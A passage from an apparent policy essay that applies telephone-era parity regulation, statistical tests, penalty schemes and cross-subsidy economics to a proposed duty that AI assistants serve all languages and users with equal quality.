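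This is a serious weakness, because a new company with few customers depends heavily on each order. The incumbents proposed combining the results of small companies, but good service to one could then hide terrible service to another, or one company's bad month could make the whole group fail. California decided to combine only samples of one to four cases and to test all larger samples separately.

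Fixed targets have a similar problem with small samples. If 90 percent of orders must be on time and a company places only five, one late order lowers the result to 80 percent. The California Public Utilities Commission therefore allowed one late order in samples of two to nine, and two in samples of ten to twenty.

The modified z test also assumes that averages follow a bell curve. This is doubtful for small samples of repair times, because most repairs are quick and a few take weeks. California told companies to convert each time to its logarithm, which reduces the influence of very long delays. The example above leaves out this step. The conversion can reverse the result, as it did in one set of simulated data. Rivals' customers had the worse average, 9.94 against 8.29, and the incumbent failed the test at the 10 percent significance level. After the conversion, rivals' customers appeared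 to get better service and the incumbent passed easily. The commission still adopted logarithms for the trial, but it invited proposals for dealing with extreme delays separately, because a few of them could ruin a new company's reputation.

### When the average hides the worst cases

In the commission's example, an incumbent's customers and a rival's customers both wait seven days on average for a new line, but the incumbent's wait between six and eight days and the rival's between one and thirteen. The incumbent can therefore promise every customer a line within eight days, while the rival can promise only thirteen. The modified z is still zero because the averages are equal.

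In *A Single, Powerful, Nonparametric Statistic for Continuous-data Telecommunications Parity Testing* (2005), Opdyke, who ran a data analysis consultancy, considers the modified t formula fundamentally flawed. He writes that three of the four main telecommunications incumbents' plans relied on it. He found that it had "literally zero power" to detect worse service in many realistic situations, particularly when rivals' customers got service that was equal or better on average but less predictable. A company could also manipulate the result to hide unequal treatment.

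His alternative runs several tests, some of which compare the spread of waiting times as well as the average, and uses whichever gives the strongest evidence of worse service. Running several tests creates more chances for a false alarm, so he multiplies each probability by 1.8 or 2.8 to compensate. He took these multipliers from simulations and had not yet proved them mathematically.

Opdyke is right that customers care about reliability as well as averages. But a test of spread also counts unusually fast service against the company, since a few one-day installations increase the spread as much as a few thirteen-day ones. A regulator worried about long waits could instead compare the share of customers who waited more than ten days. That measure is easier to explain, and it captures long waits that an average can obscure, just as SAIDI, the electricity index, can obscure a few very long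 power cuts.

AI assistants need a similar check. If graders score answers from one to five, English answers that all score four have the same average as Hindi answers of which three-quarters score five and the rest score one. Hindi speakers will probably mind the bad answers more than they enjoy the excellent ones, especially if they are asking about medicines.

### Testing an assistant

For answers that are either right or wrong, the California Public Utilities Commission used a version of the formula for percentages:

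z = (group's share − reference share) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the reference share, which for a telephone company was its performance for its own customers. Suppose an assistant answers 90 percent of 2,000 English prompts correctly, and 86 percent of 400 prompts in another language. The denominator is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 × (1/2,000 + 1/400), which is about 0.0164. Dividing −0.04 by this gives a z of about −2.43. With equal accuracy, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in a hundred tests. (With so few wrong answers, California would have used a more exact calculation called Fisher's test, which leads to the same conclusion here.)

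The calculation assumes that the 400 prompts are independent. If they are ten rewordings of each of 40 questions, the assistant may get all ten right or all ten wrong, and the test then contains little more information than 40 prompts would. If this happens for every question, z shrinks to about −0.83, which isn't enough to fail the test even at the 20 percent significance level. The most striking result of the Rufus experiment had this limitation.

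A regulator testing many groups will also get false alarms. If it tests 40 languages with a 5 percent false alarm rate for each, two will fail on average even if the assistant serves them all equally well. If the results are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will fail. An opponent of the duty could fairly object that a provider serving every language equally well would still be accused of discrimination after most rounds of testing.

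The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the 40 languages, but then z must fall below about −3.02, and the four-point gap would no longer count as a failure. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made 63 comparisons in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* and used a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags. A regulator could also retest any language that fails, using new prompts. If a language had to fail both tests at the 5 percent level, 40 equally well-served languages would produce, on average, one false alarm every ten rounds. Retesting an assistant is quick, whereas a regulator retesting telephone repairs must wait for more lines to break.

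Very large tests create the opposite problem. With a million prompts in each language, accuracy of 90 percent in one and 89.9 percent in the other gives a z of about −2.36. The gap is almost certainly real, but it amounts to one more wrong answer in every thousand, which no user would notice. A rule therefore needs to set the smallest gap that matters. Verizon proposed minimum differences for nine of California's roughly thirty telephone measures, and the California Public Utilities Commission saw merit in the idea but did not require it. For an assistant, the minimum should depend on how much a mistake could harm the user, with a smaller minimum for questions about drug doses than for film trivia.

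The regulator must then decide who has the burden of proof. If a test on 400 prompts finds a four-point gap, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the real gap is at least 1.3 points. That proves a violation if the law allows a gap of one point, but not if it allows two, even though the best estimate is twice that limit. The regulator could instead require the provider to prove that the gap is below the limit. A small test would then make it harder for the provider to prove compliance, giving it a reason to test small languages thoroughly. I think this is the better rule for large companies, since more testing costs them little, but it would be harsh on small ones.

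### Choosing the prompts

Asking the same questions in both languages makes a test more sensitive, because some questions are hard in any language. Suppose a tester puts 400 questions to the assistant in both English and Yoruba. It answers 24 correctly only in English and 8 correctly only in Yoruba, so the gap is again four points. A matched-pairs test uses only these 32 questions, since the other 368 had the same result in both languages. It divides 8 − 24 by the square root of 8 + 24, which gives a z of about −2.83. Using a separate set of 400 questions for each language, with the same two accuracy rates, would give a z of only about −1.89.

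Matching works only if the two versions differ only in what the tester wants to study. Harvey and colleagues criticise an earlier collection that pairs tweets in African American English with Standard American English "translations" by paid online workers. The workers were instructed to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons, so the translations were also more formal. They often removed swear words too, despite instructions to keep nearly all of them, and in more than a tenth of the pairs the original contained more swearing than the translation. If a model responded badly to the original, testers couldn't tell whether the dialect or the swearing was the cause.

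Translating prompts between languages has similar risks. A clumsy translation may make a question harder, as probably happened in some of Meta's agent tests. Even an accurate translation may produce a question that few speakers of the language would ask. A Yoruba speaker in Lagos is more likely to ask about Nigerian tax than about the American tax form in the English original. Because translated questions alone would miss gaps in local knowledge, tests should also include questions written by speakers of each language, even though these can't be matched as closely across languages.

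Using real conversations avoids artificial prompts but makes comparison harder. Suppose an assistant gets 95 percent of easy questions and 70 percent of hard ones right in both languages. If 80 percent of English speakers' questions are easy and only half of Hindi speakers' are, its overall accuracy is 90 percent in English and 82.5 percent in Hindi. A provider could correct for this by comparing easy and hard questions separately. But deciding which questions are hard takes some judgement, and a provider that classed every question its assistant answered badly in Hindi as hard would make most of the gap disappear.

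The right method depends on whether the duty covers only how the provider treats each account, or also how well the assistant handles people's language and wording. A regulator should settle that before ordering a test.

### Grading the answers

A large test needs another AI model to grade the answers, and the grader may also work less well in some languages. Suppose an assistant is right 90 percent of the time in both English and Yoruba, but the grader rejects 1 percent of the correct English answers and 5 percent of the correct Yoruba ones. The measured accuracy is then 89.1 percent in English and 85.5 percent in Yoruba, a gap of 3.6 points caused entirely by the grader. The grader could also miss mistakes in Yoruba, which would make the assistant look better than it is.

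Adding prompts doesn't help, because the grader makes the same kinds of mistake on the new ones, and the false gap just looks more certain. The remedy is to have people who speak the language check a sample of the grades, including answers the grader accepted. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 answers by hand, mostly ones their software had marked wrong or couldn't read, and agreed with it 98.7 percent of the time. That is reassuring for their test, which was mostly multiple-choice and numerical questions. Zhou and colleagues' grader, which scored the quality of whole replies, agreed only moderately with people.

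A regulator should require a separate check for each language, because an acceptable overall agreement rate can hide a poor one for Yoruba. It could then adjust the results for the grader's known mistakes, or refuse to rely on the grader where those mistakes are as large as the gap being measured.

### A 15 percent flag for slow replies and denials

Speed is easier to measure than accuracy, and Besanson and Celani suggest a threshold for it in their Neutral Inference proposal. Auditors would compare the service a provider gives its own products with the service it gives outside companies that use its API, but only for requests of the same type, region and service tier. If the outside companies' results were more than 15 percent worse over a rolling seven days, the auditors would flag the gap unless the provider had documented an objective reason for it.

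The threshold applies to the slowest replies and to the share of requests the provider denies because a customer has reached its quota. Besanson and Celani measure the slowest replies by the 95th and 99th percentiles of response time, the times within which 95 and 99 percent of replies arrive. If 95 percent of replies in the provider's own app arrive within four seconds, an outside company's figure is flagged when it exceeds 4.6 seconds. This partly answers Opdyke's criticism, because many fast replies can't offset a few very slow ones.

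Besanson and Celani offer the 15 percent figure as an example and don't derive it from evidence about what harms customers. It also works badly for rare events. If the provider denies 10 in every 10,000 of its own app's requests and 12 in every 10,000 of a rival's, the rival's rate is 20 percent higher and the auditors flag it, although hardly anyone would notice the difference. If the rates are 10 percent and 11 percent, the rival's is only 10 percent higher and the auditors don't flag it, although the provider denies one more of the rival's requests in every hundred. The rule would work better if it also set a minimum gap in the number of denials.

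Chance also affects a small customer's slowest replies. If the customer sends 1,000 requests in a week, its 99th percentile response time depends on about the ten slowest, so one brief network fault could push that figure over the limit. Auditors could measure such customers over a longer period.

Some gaps have legitimate causes. For example, the provider's app may run in the same data centre as the model, so its requests travel a shorter distance. Besanson and Celani propose that auditors allow for such causes and check whether a persistent gap remains. But a provider could still present a deliberate delay as a by-product of its network's design.

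### Silent changes and substituted models

A provider can replace a model overnight without telling anyone, whereas telephone lines change little from one month's test to the next. If auditors test English in March and Yoruba in May, an update in April could create or hide a gap between them. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by preparing the same prompt in every system they were comparing and sending all the copies within seconds. A regulator could test languages the same way. It could also require providers to keep a dated record of model changes, because an assistant that passes in January may serve one group much worse by February.

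A provider could also send some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the one it advertises. Suppose the advertised model is right 90 percent of the time and the substitute 70 percent. If the provider uses the substitute for a tenth of a customer's requests, accuracy falls to 88 percent. With the same numbers of prompts as in the earlier example, z would be about −1.22, so the provider would narrowly pass the test at the 10 percent significance level.

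*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a more sensitive test that needs only the text of the replies. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Legitimate settings, such as one that makes a model's wording more varied, shift the scores of all the replies together. A substitute model produces individual replies that are unusual for the advertised model under any of these settings, so the test looks for an excess of such replies. The researchers tried it on nearly 144,000 replies, including some from 26 services that were honestly running the model they advertised. Other tests that had to tolerate the same settings couldn't detect a 10 percent substitution from 200 requests.

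To measure how surprising a reply is, an auditor has to run the advertised model. Outsiders can do this for open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma, which the experiment used, but not for GPT or Claude. For those models, a regulator would need the provider's help or access to its records of which model answered each request. The test also detects only secret substitutions. If a provider says it chooses a model automatically for each request, as Google does for free Gemini users, auditors would need to compare how often each group gets the better model.

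Providers could also try to cheat the auditors. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that recognises test questions and sends them to the proper model, and one that randomly mixes replies from the proper model and a substitute to make the substitution harder to detect. An AI provider can read every prompt, whereas Royal Mail can't tell its auditors' test letters from ordinary post. Well-known exam questions are easy to spot, and so are hundreds of neatly translated questions from a single new account. Auditors would need fresh questions that look like ordinary use, sent from many accounts at a natural pace.

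### Why apps and APIs need separate tests

Most tests of AI assistants use the API, because software can send it thousands of questions. The general public uses the app, where standing instructions, safeguards and features such as web search can change the answers. An auditor who tests only the API may be measuring a service most people never use.

Tests run through an API can give a different picture from what people see in the app. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, tested AI models before three state elections in 2024. Through the API, Google's Gemini gave inaccurate answers 45 percent of the time before the votes in Thuringia and Saxony, and 60 percent before the one in Brandenburg. These results suggested that voters were being misinformed, but the Gemini app blocked election questions so effectively that its users mostly got no answer. A regulator would need different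 remedies for these two failures.

In a broader comparison, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026, covering seven versions and nine standard tests. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and gave more consistent results when the researchers repeated a question. For ChatGPT, the gap between the app and the API was about as large as the gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API.

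The cause of the gap is uncertain. Providers don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the app, so the researchers had to choose the closest match. Adding published copies of the apps' standing instructions to the API requests, or changing the API's settings, didn't reliably remove the gap. The researchers switched off web search where they could, so the results don't show how well the apps do with all their features. Still, the average gap is nearly as large as the four-point gap in the language example. A regulator who tested English through the API and Yoruba through the app could mistake this gap for unequal treatment of Yoruba speakers.

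In the experiment, outside businesses that buy API access appeared to get slightly better answers than the provider's own users. Telephone regulators had worried about the opposite, that a company would keep its best service for itself. The experiment didn't cover speed or early access to new models, so it doesn't rule out favouritism there.

The difference between an assistant's app and its API can change from one version to the next, so auditors can't apply a standard correction to API results. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' health questions to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's API, three times each. With GPT-5.3, the app asked the patient for more information in 76 percent of its replies and the API in 54 percent. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 52 percent for the app and 77 percent for the API. A good follow-up question can matter a great deal to someone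 who has described a symptom badly, and an auditor using only the API would have underrated the app with GPT-5.3 and overrated it with GPT-5.4. The medical content of the replies differed much less.

Testing the app is slow. To avoid triggering the providers' defences against automated use, Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and they cut six standard tests from 28,659 questions to 858. At that pace, sending an app 400 prompts in each of 40 languages would take about 13 days, and the provider might change the model in that time.

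Pu and colleagues want regulators to require companies that offer health advice to consumers to give researchers automated access to the same service. This would make large tests of the service practical, including features such as connected medical records. The provider would also know which requests come from auditors. A regulator could use this access for most of its testing and send some of the same questions from ordinary accounts, to check that the provider isn't giving auditors better answers than customers.

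## How the duty is enforced

A company can keep giving some customers worse service if nobody notices, or if the penalty costs less than the improvement. American telephone regulators faced both problems after 1996. They offered the local monopolies a valuable permission in return for opening their networks and, after granting it, used automatic payments to keep service from slipping.

### Long-distance service as a reward

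The breakup of AT&T in 1984 created regional "Bell" companies, which had local monopolies but couldn't sell most long-distance calls. Section 271 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, allowed a Bell company to sell long-distance service in its home states once the FCC approved (U.S. Code, *Bell operating company entry into interLATA services*). Darr (2001), in *Issues in Post-Entry Performance Planning*, explains that the company had to satisfy a 14-point checklist on opening its local network, comply with rules on separating the new business, and show that its entry would serve the public interest.

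This gave a Bell company a strong reason to treat rivals well until approval, but much less reason afterwards. In October 1999 the rivals' trade association, CompTel (1999), warned that New York's Bell company, Bell Atlantic, had promised too little to prevent "backsliding".

The FCC's *Overview of Enforcement Authority* lists the powers it kept after approval. The agency could order a company to correct a problem, fine it, stop it from signing up new long-distance customers or, in extreme cases, revoke its permission. But revoking permission would also have hurt people who had already bought the company's long-distance service, so the threat was hard to carry out.

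The FCC therefore wanted penalties that applied without a lawsuit. The Act didn't require them, but Darr shows that the FCC's decisions made a "performance plan" a key criterion for approval. Such a plan sets out how the service rivals receive is measured and what the company must pay when it falls short. In New York and Texas, the first plans put 36 percent of the company's net revenue at risk.

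### Bell Atlantic's lost orders

The FCC approved Bell Atlantic's application on 22 December 1999, and the company began selling long-distance service in New York two weeks later. By February the FCC was investigating it for losing rivals' orders. When a rival sent an order, Bell Atlantic's computers had to confirm or reject it, and later report that the work was complete and that the customer's billing had moved to the rival. Many of these notices came late or not at all. Without the billing notice, a rival couldn't safily bill its new customer, because Bell Atlantic might still be billing them too.

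According to the settlement, the FCC's *Bell Atlantic-New York Authorization Under Section 271 of the Communications Act* (2000), rivals reported trouble with 33,000 orders in November, 60,000 in December, more than 86,000 in January and 48,000 in the first eleven days of February.

These figures are consistent with backsliding but don't prove it, because the trouble reports nearly doubled before Bell Atlantic had sold any long-distance service. A computer system overwhelmed by new orders would produce much the same figures as a company that had stopped trying. Two days before the settlement, Bell Atlantic (2000) said in a statement headed "Stop Complaining, Start Competing" that local competition was exploding.

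Bell Atlantic denied any violation but settled in March 2000. It paid $3 million to the U.S. Treasury, installed new software and sent the FCC weekly reports backed by an officer's sworn statement. If its average score on three new measurements stayed below 90 percent for two weeks, it would owe $4 million, plus another $8 million for a third week and $12 million for a fourth. It could avoid these payments by halting new long-distance sales until its service recovered. New York's regulator separately ordered it to pay $10 million to the affected rivals.

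In June the FCC reported "substantial improvements" and stopped monitoring. The case had taken four and a half months. One FCC commissioner, Gloria Tristani, thought the settlement too lenient. Channel Futures quotes her view that Bell Atlantic should have had to prove it still met the conditions for its permission.

The FCC could act quickly because rivals had documented tens of thousands of failures and because it could interrupt a business that Bell Atlantic had spent years trying to enter, a combination of advantages that few regulators have.

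### New York's automatic credits

Bell Atlantic became Verizon in 2000. Verizon's *Performance Assurance Plan* (2006) gives the version of New York's rules that applied from March 2007. Around the 25th of each month, Verizon had to report how well it had served rivals the previous month. On each measurement, it scored 0 if it met the standard, −1 if it missed and −2 if it missed badly.

One part of the plan combined these scores into weighted averages across all rivals. Moving a working line to a rival on time counted ten times as much as answering certain database queries quickly. Verizon owed rivals credits on their bills when an average was worse than chance could easily explain. Another part listed critical measurements, and Verizon owed credits if it missed even one.

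A rival could also qualify for credits individually if Verizon served the industry adequately but served that rival very badly. In the plan's worked example, Verizon had to confirm 95 percent of orders on time and narrowly did so for rivals as a whole. One rival got only 84 of its 100 confirmations on time, 11 fewer than the standard required, so Verizon credited it $368 for each of those 11, or $4,048. Another rival got 88 percent of its 200 confirmations on time, 14 too few, but received nothing because individual credits began only below 85 percent.

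The credits could not exceed $101.2 million a year, or about $8.4 million a month, and each part of the plan had its own limit. Once Verizon reached a part's limit, worse service that month would add no more credits under that part. Verizon also couldn't raise other charges to recover the credits.

Verizon could ask the regulator to adjust a bad result. It could argue that a single event, such as a cable failure, had caused many of the faults, or that a rival's unusual behaviour was responsible. Where the standard was a fixed target, it could also cite a storm or another event beyond its control. Rivals could reply, and the regulator's staff then had 15 business days to rule. Verizon withheld the disputed credits until the ruling and owed up to two months' interest if it lost.

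Rivals received the data behind their own results. A rival with good cause to doubt the figures could have an outside auditor check them, but it had to pay the auditor if the auditor found no material error. This rule probably discouraged frivolous challenges, but also some reasonable ones from small companies.

### New Jersey's rising credits

In New Jersey's plan, as Verizon (2021) describes it, credits grow with the size and duration of a failure. For most percentage measurements, Verizon owes a rival $35 for each affected order if it misses the standard by less than 5 percentage points, $75 if it misses by 5 to 15 points, and $150 if it misses by more. The credit doubles if Verizon misses the same standard for a second month in a row, triples in the third month, and is five times the original amount from the fourth month on.

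Suppose Verizon confirms only 84 percent of every rival's orders on time when the standard is 95 percent. A rival with 100 orders gets an $825 credit for the 11 orders by which Verizon missed the standard. If nothing improves, the credit rises to $1,650 in the second month and $4,125 in the fourth. These increases may persuade a company to fix its ordering system even if paying the first month's credit was cheaper.

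There is no annual cap. If the credits for all rivals exceed $25 million in one month, Verizon may ask the regulator to excuse it from the excess, which it keeps in escrow until the regulator decides.

New Jersey also penalises late and inaccurate reports. Verizon owes the state $5,000 for each day a report is late. If it wrongly reports that it met a standard and the mistake affects rivals' credits by at least $1,000, it must pay the rivals what they should have received and pay the state $1,000 a day from the date of the original report. These amounts are small for a company of Verizon's size, but they make concealing a failure more expensive than admitting it.

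### Whether the payments worked

The best data on results come from SBC, the Bell company in Texas, whose plan became a model for other states. *Regulatory Performance Measurement Plans and the Development of Competitive Local Exchange Telecommunications* (Sappington, Wood and colleagues, 2003) analysed SBC's own figures for the year to August 2002. On measures that compared SBC's service to rivals with its service to its own customers, SBC treated rivals significantly better 2.3 times as often as significantly worse. It made payments on only 0.01 percent of the transactions that could have triggered them.

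There were 4.9 billion transactions, so that percentage means SBC paid for roughly half a million of them. Most of the transactions must have been routine computer exchanges, which matter much less to a customer than a missed installation. Sappington and colleagues had no comparison with a state that lacked a plan, so their figures don't show whether the payments caused the good service.

Rivals suspected that the payments were too low to change anything. SBC paid them $657,250 in Michigan in January 2003, or about $5,200 for each of the 126 companies. Some critics, including AT&T, saw the continued payments as proof that the Bell companies treated penalties as a cost of doing business. Wood and Sappington (2004), in *On the design of performance measurement plans in the telecommunications industry*, reply that a company will keep paying even if it treats everyone alike, because random variation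 produces some bad months and the plans give no credit for good ones. In their simulations, a company could owe penalties even when the service it gave rivals was on average 30 percent better than its own.

Both sides may be right, because steady payments don't prove discrimination, but a payment can still be too small to deter it. If a household gives up on a rival and returns to the old company at $40 a month, the company recovers a $75 credit within two months. Sappington and colleagues recommend basing payments on the harm customers suffer, which would address the critics' complaint. They also want regulators to reward unusually good service, which would balance out the random variation but charge rivals extra for quality they hadn't asked for.

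Some evidence suggests that larger payments changed behaviour. The FCC had approved SBC's purchase of another Bell company, Ameritech, on condition that SBC pay up to $1.125 billion over three years if it treated rivals badly. The Los Angeles Times' *SBC Pays FCC $6.1 Million for Missed Goals* (2000) reports that after three months of missed goals, mostly in the former Ameritech states, SBC said it had moved technicians there and invested more. This is SBC's own account, but the response it describes was aimed at the states where it had missed most of its goals.

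SBC's reports were less reliable. Security Sales & Integration's *FCC Fines SBC $88,000 for Not Complying with Merger Conditions* describes an audit that found SBC had used the wrong benchmarks and left out important data for up to 13 months. An $88,000 fine is unlikely to deter misreporting by a company that might owe millions if it reported accurately.

Traditional complaints took longer than the automatic payments. Another merger condition, from 1999, required SBC to let rivals use part of its network for certain calls. The FCC fined SBC $6 million in October 2002 for refusing. According to Converge Digest (2003), the FCC upheld a complaint from two rivals the following April, and only then could the rivals file for damages.

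### What each remedy needs

The telephone cases suggest what different remedies depend on, and which of them would be hardest to apply to AI assistants.

| Remedy | What it needs to work | Main difficulty with AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic payments | A measurement fixed in advance and an account to credit | Free users have no bill |
| Fines | Evidence, and an amount that exceeds the gain | Large providers can absorb small fines |
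| Complaints | Customers who know they got worse service | Users can't see other people's answers |
| Private lawsuits | A legal right and a loss worth suing over | Each user's loss is usually small |
| Independent audits | Access to records and to the service people use | Providers can recognise test questions |
| Published results | Customers with a better alternative | Competing assistants may share the weakness |
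| Loss of a permission | Something the company wants and the regulator controls | Selling an assistant generally requires no licence |

The Texas plan offers a way to deal with free users. When SBC gave its rivals as a group poor service for three months in a row, it paid the state treasury as well as the rivals. In the same way, a regulator could make an AI provider pay into a fund for improving service in a neglected language. It could also require the provider to give the affected users a better model for a while. This would help Yoruba speakers, because Anthropic's most capable models lose much less accuracy in Yoruba than its small ones do, but it would achieve little in a language that every model handles badly.

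Complaints are a poor way to detect unequal answers, because a user sees only her own conversations. Publishing results for each language would let consumer groups and researchers complain on behalf of many users. A regulator should pay for an audit whenever the challenger had reasonable grounds, because New York's rule on audit costs would deter most charities.

Models also change faster than regulators decide cases. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI replaced the everyday model for ChatGPT's free users within about two months, less than half the time it took to resolve Bell Atlantic's lost orders. If a finding of unequal service applied only to a particular model, the provider could end the case by retiring that model, even if its replacement had the same fault. The finding should apply to the product and the affected group of users, such as ChatGPT and the people who use it in Yoruba. New Jersey's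 multiplier could then keep rising from one version to the next until the assistant passed a new test.

Besanson and Celani propose periodic audits with standard tests, interim measures when an audit finds discrimination, and penalties tied to a provider's revenue from running its models. Interim orders work best for problems that a provider can fix quickly. For example, a provider can give an outside company equal priority in the queue the same day, and reverse the change if the auditors turn out to be wrong. Interim orders are less useful when a model is weak in a language such as Dzongkha, because a provider can't make it fluent within days.

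Penalties based on revenue would rise with the size of the provider, unlike New Jersey's fixed amounts. Besanson and Celani don't suggest a percentage, however, and revenue from running models is hard to isolate when a company sells its assistant together with other products. A free assistant may bring in none. The company's total revenue would be simpler to use, but a large company with a small AI business might then face a penalty out of proportion to the harm.

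Automatic penalties would also repeat the problem of false alarms. Using a simulation, Sappington and colleagues estimated that in one month in Michigan, SBC would wrongly pay 86 percent of its rivals unless the plan excused some failures as probably due to chance. With that allowance, the figure fell to 11 percent. For AI assistants, it would be sensible to limit automatic payments to outages and delays, which a provider can log precisely, and to have a person review the evidence before penalising gaps in accuracy.

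Section 271 has no close equivalent for AI assistants, because companies were already selling them before anyone proposed a duty. Withdrawing an assistant that works badly in Hindi would leave Hindi speakers with nothing. The option in Bell Atlantic's settlement is more promising. A regulator could stop a provider from signing up new subscribers to its most expensive plan until the provider fixed the problem. This would cost the provider money without taking anything away from existing users. Congress would have to authorise it explicitly.

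### Who could enforce a duty in the United States

No American agency has a clear mandate to make AI assistants serve people equally well. The FCC's power over common carriers probably doesn't cover AI assistants, for the same reasons that courts struck down its net neutrality rules.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A provider that promised one model and secretly supplied another, or sold priority access it didn't give, would be an obvious target for enforcement. Poor service in one dialect isn't deceptive unless the company claimed otherwise. To treat it as unfair, the FTC would have to show a substantial injury that users couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties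 if the company breaks it. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and many states also let consumers sue.

Classifying AI providers as common carriers could weaken this protection. The FTC Act exempts common carriers regulated under the Communications Act from the FTC's authority, at least for their carrier services. If Congress put AI assistants under the Communications Act, it would need to preserve the FTC's role or give another agency equivalent powers.

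Competition law offers limited help. After Bell Atlantic (later Verizon) lost track of orders from its rivals, a New York law firm that bought local telephone service from AT&T sued under antitrust law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that breaking the 1996 Act's duties to rivals was not in itself an antitrust violation. The Court was reluctant to make companies share with competitors, and noted that regulators had already dealt with the problem. AI providers have no such regulator, but the Court's reluctance to require sharing would still apply to them. Besanson and Celani accept that *Trinko* limits what American antitrust law can do for their proposal.

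Civil rights law mostly covers deliberate discrimination. A federal law from 1866 gives people of every race the same right to make and enforce contracts, but a customer must prove that she would have been treated differently if not for her race. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to businesses of every kind, includes primary language among its protected characteristics, and sets minimum damages of $4,000. But it also generally requires intentional discrimination, and it doesn't require businesses to offer service in languages other than English.

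### Who could enforce a duty in the European Union

The European Commission has stronger powers, but they come from laws with other purposes. It can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue under the Digital Services Act, which now covers ChatGPT's search feature. The limit under the Digital Markets Act is 10 percent for a first offence, but the Commission hasn't designated any AI assistant under that law. The EU's AI Act requires model providers to supply documentation, which Besanson and Celani think could support audits without revealing the models.

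EU consumer law already protects some free users. A 2019 directive on digital content and services covers people who provide personal data instead of money, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or meet legal requirements. The service must match its description and work as well as consumers can reasonably expect, which is closer to a minimum standard than to a requirement to serve all users equally well. If the service falls short, a user can demand a correction and, if that fails, end the contract. A paying user can instead ask for a price reduction.

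The EU's 2000 directive against direct and indirect racial discrimination comes closer to an equal quality duty. A company can defend a neutral practice that disadvantages an ethnic group only by showing that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to disprove it. Each member state must also have a public body that helps victims pursue complaints.

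A Kurdish speaker in Germany might use this law to challenge an assistant that works much worse in Kurdish than in German. She would have to persuade a court that worse service in one language can amount to ethnic discrimination, and the provider could respond that it had too little Kurdish text to do better. She would also need evidence about the answers the assistant gives other people, so her claim would probably depend on tests by an equality body, independent researchers or the provider itself.

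## Who pays for equal quality

Bringing service up to the ordinary standard for a remote village or speakers of a small language can cost more than those users will pay. Utilities usually made up the difference by charging their other customers more. Economists call this a cross-subsidy only under fairly strict conditions, which a uniform price often doesn't meet.

### Faulhaber's test

The American economist Gerald Faulhaber set out the conditions in a 1975 article. In *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* (2005), he noted that regulators and scholars routinely cited the article but that its two tests were often misapplied.

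Suppose a company serves two groups of customers, A and B, at a total cost of 100. Serving A alone would cost 70 and serving B alone would cost 60, so serving them together saves 30.

- The stand-alone cost test sets a ceiling. Neither group should pay more than it would cost to serve that group by itself, which is 70 for A and 60 for B.
- The incremental cost test sets a floor. Each group should pay at least the cost it adds. Adding A to B raises the total from 60 to 100, so A should pay at least 40. Adding B to A raises it from 70 to 100, so B should pay at least 30.

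If A pays 75 and B pays 25, A subsidises B, because A pays 5 more than it would cost to serve A alone, and B pays 5 less than the company would save by dropping B.

When a company's revenue equals its costs, the two tests always agree, because if A pays more than 70, B pays less than 30. They can disagree when the company makes a profit. If A pays 75 and B pays 35, A is overcharged but B covers the cost it adds, so the extra money goes to the company's owners, not to B.

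The test permits very unequal prices. A could pay 70 and B 30, or A 40 and B 60, and neither would be subsidising the other. The test doesn't determine how to divide the saving of 30 fairly.

Whether customers count as subsidized also depends on how the regulator groups them. One more letter to an island adds only pennies to the cost, because the postman is going there anyway, but ending all deliveries would save his wages and the ferry fare. The islanders' postage might therefore cover the added cost of each letter but not the total cost of serving the island, so that as a group they still receive a subsidy.

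### Hidden subsidies and the rivals who undo them

Under uniform postage, local letters, which cost little to deliver, helped pay for delivering letters to islands. American telephone companies similarly used high long-distance prices to keep local prices low. Economists argued for decades about the size of that subsidy, because both kinds of call use the same wire into the house and there is no single correct way to divide its cost between them.

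These arrangements depend on the overcharged customers having no other supplier. Suppose A pays 75 and B pays 25, and the law then allows in a rival with the same costs as the old company. Serving A costs the rival 70, so it can charge 72. A's customers leave, and the old company has to serve B at a cost of 60 while collecting only 25. It must more than double B's price, find the money elsewhere or let B's service decline. Serving A and B now costs the two companies 130 in total, up from 100.

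If A had been paying 65, no rival with those costs could have won its business. A company can therefore shift costs between groups within Faulhaber's limits without inviting this kind of entry, which critics call cream-skimming. American long-distance service was an obvious target, and Brookings describes how MCI and other newcomers turned it into a commodity. *The Regulation of Public Utilities* concludes that competition forces prices towards cost and makes internal subsidies "no longer tenable".

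Hidden subsidies can also hurt rivals. The economist Baseman showed that a company with a monopoly in one market may take over a competitive market, even when separate companies could serve the two more cheaply. Suppose the cheapest network for the monopoly market, A, costs 70, and a rival can serve the competitive market, B, for 40. The monopolist instead builds a more elaborate network for A at 90, which it can extend to B for only 25. It charges A's customers 90 and B's customers 25, and the rival can't match that price in B. The total cost is 115 instead of 110, and A's captive customers pay 20 more than necessary. A regulator who checked only whether B's customers covered the added cost of serving them would find nothing wrong.

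### The Universal Service Fund

The US Congress replaced hidden telephone subsidies with open ones in 1996. The resulting Universal Service Fund has four programmes, which Judge Clement describes in *Consumers’ Research v. FCC* (2026). Lifeline usually takes $9.25 a month off the phone bills of people with low incomes. The High Cost programme pays companies to serve rural and other areas where service is expensive. Of the other two, one supports schools and libraries and the other supports rural health care.

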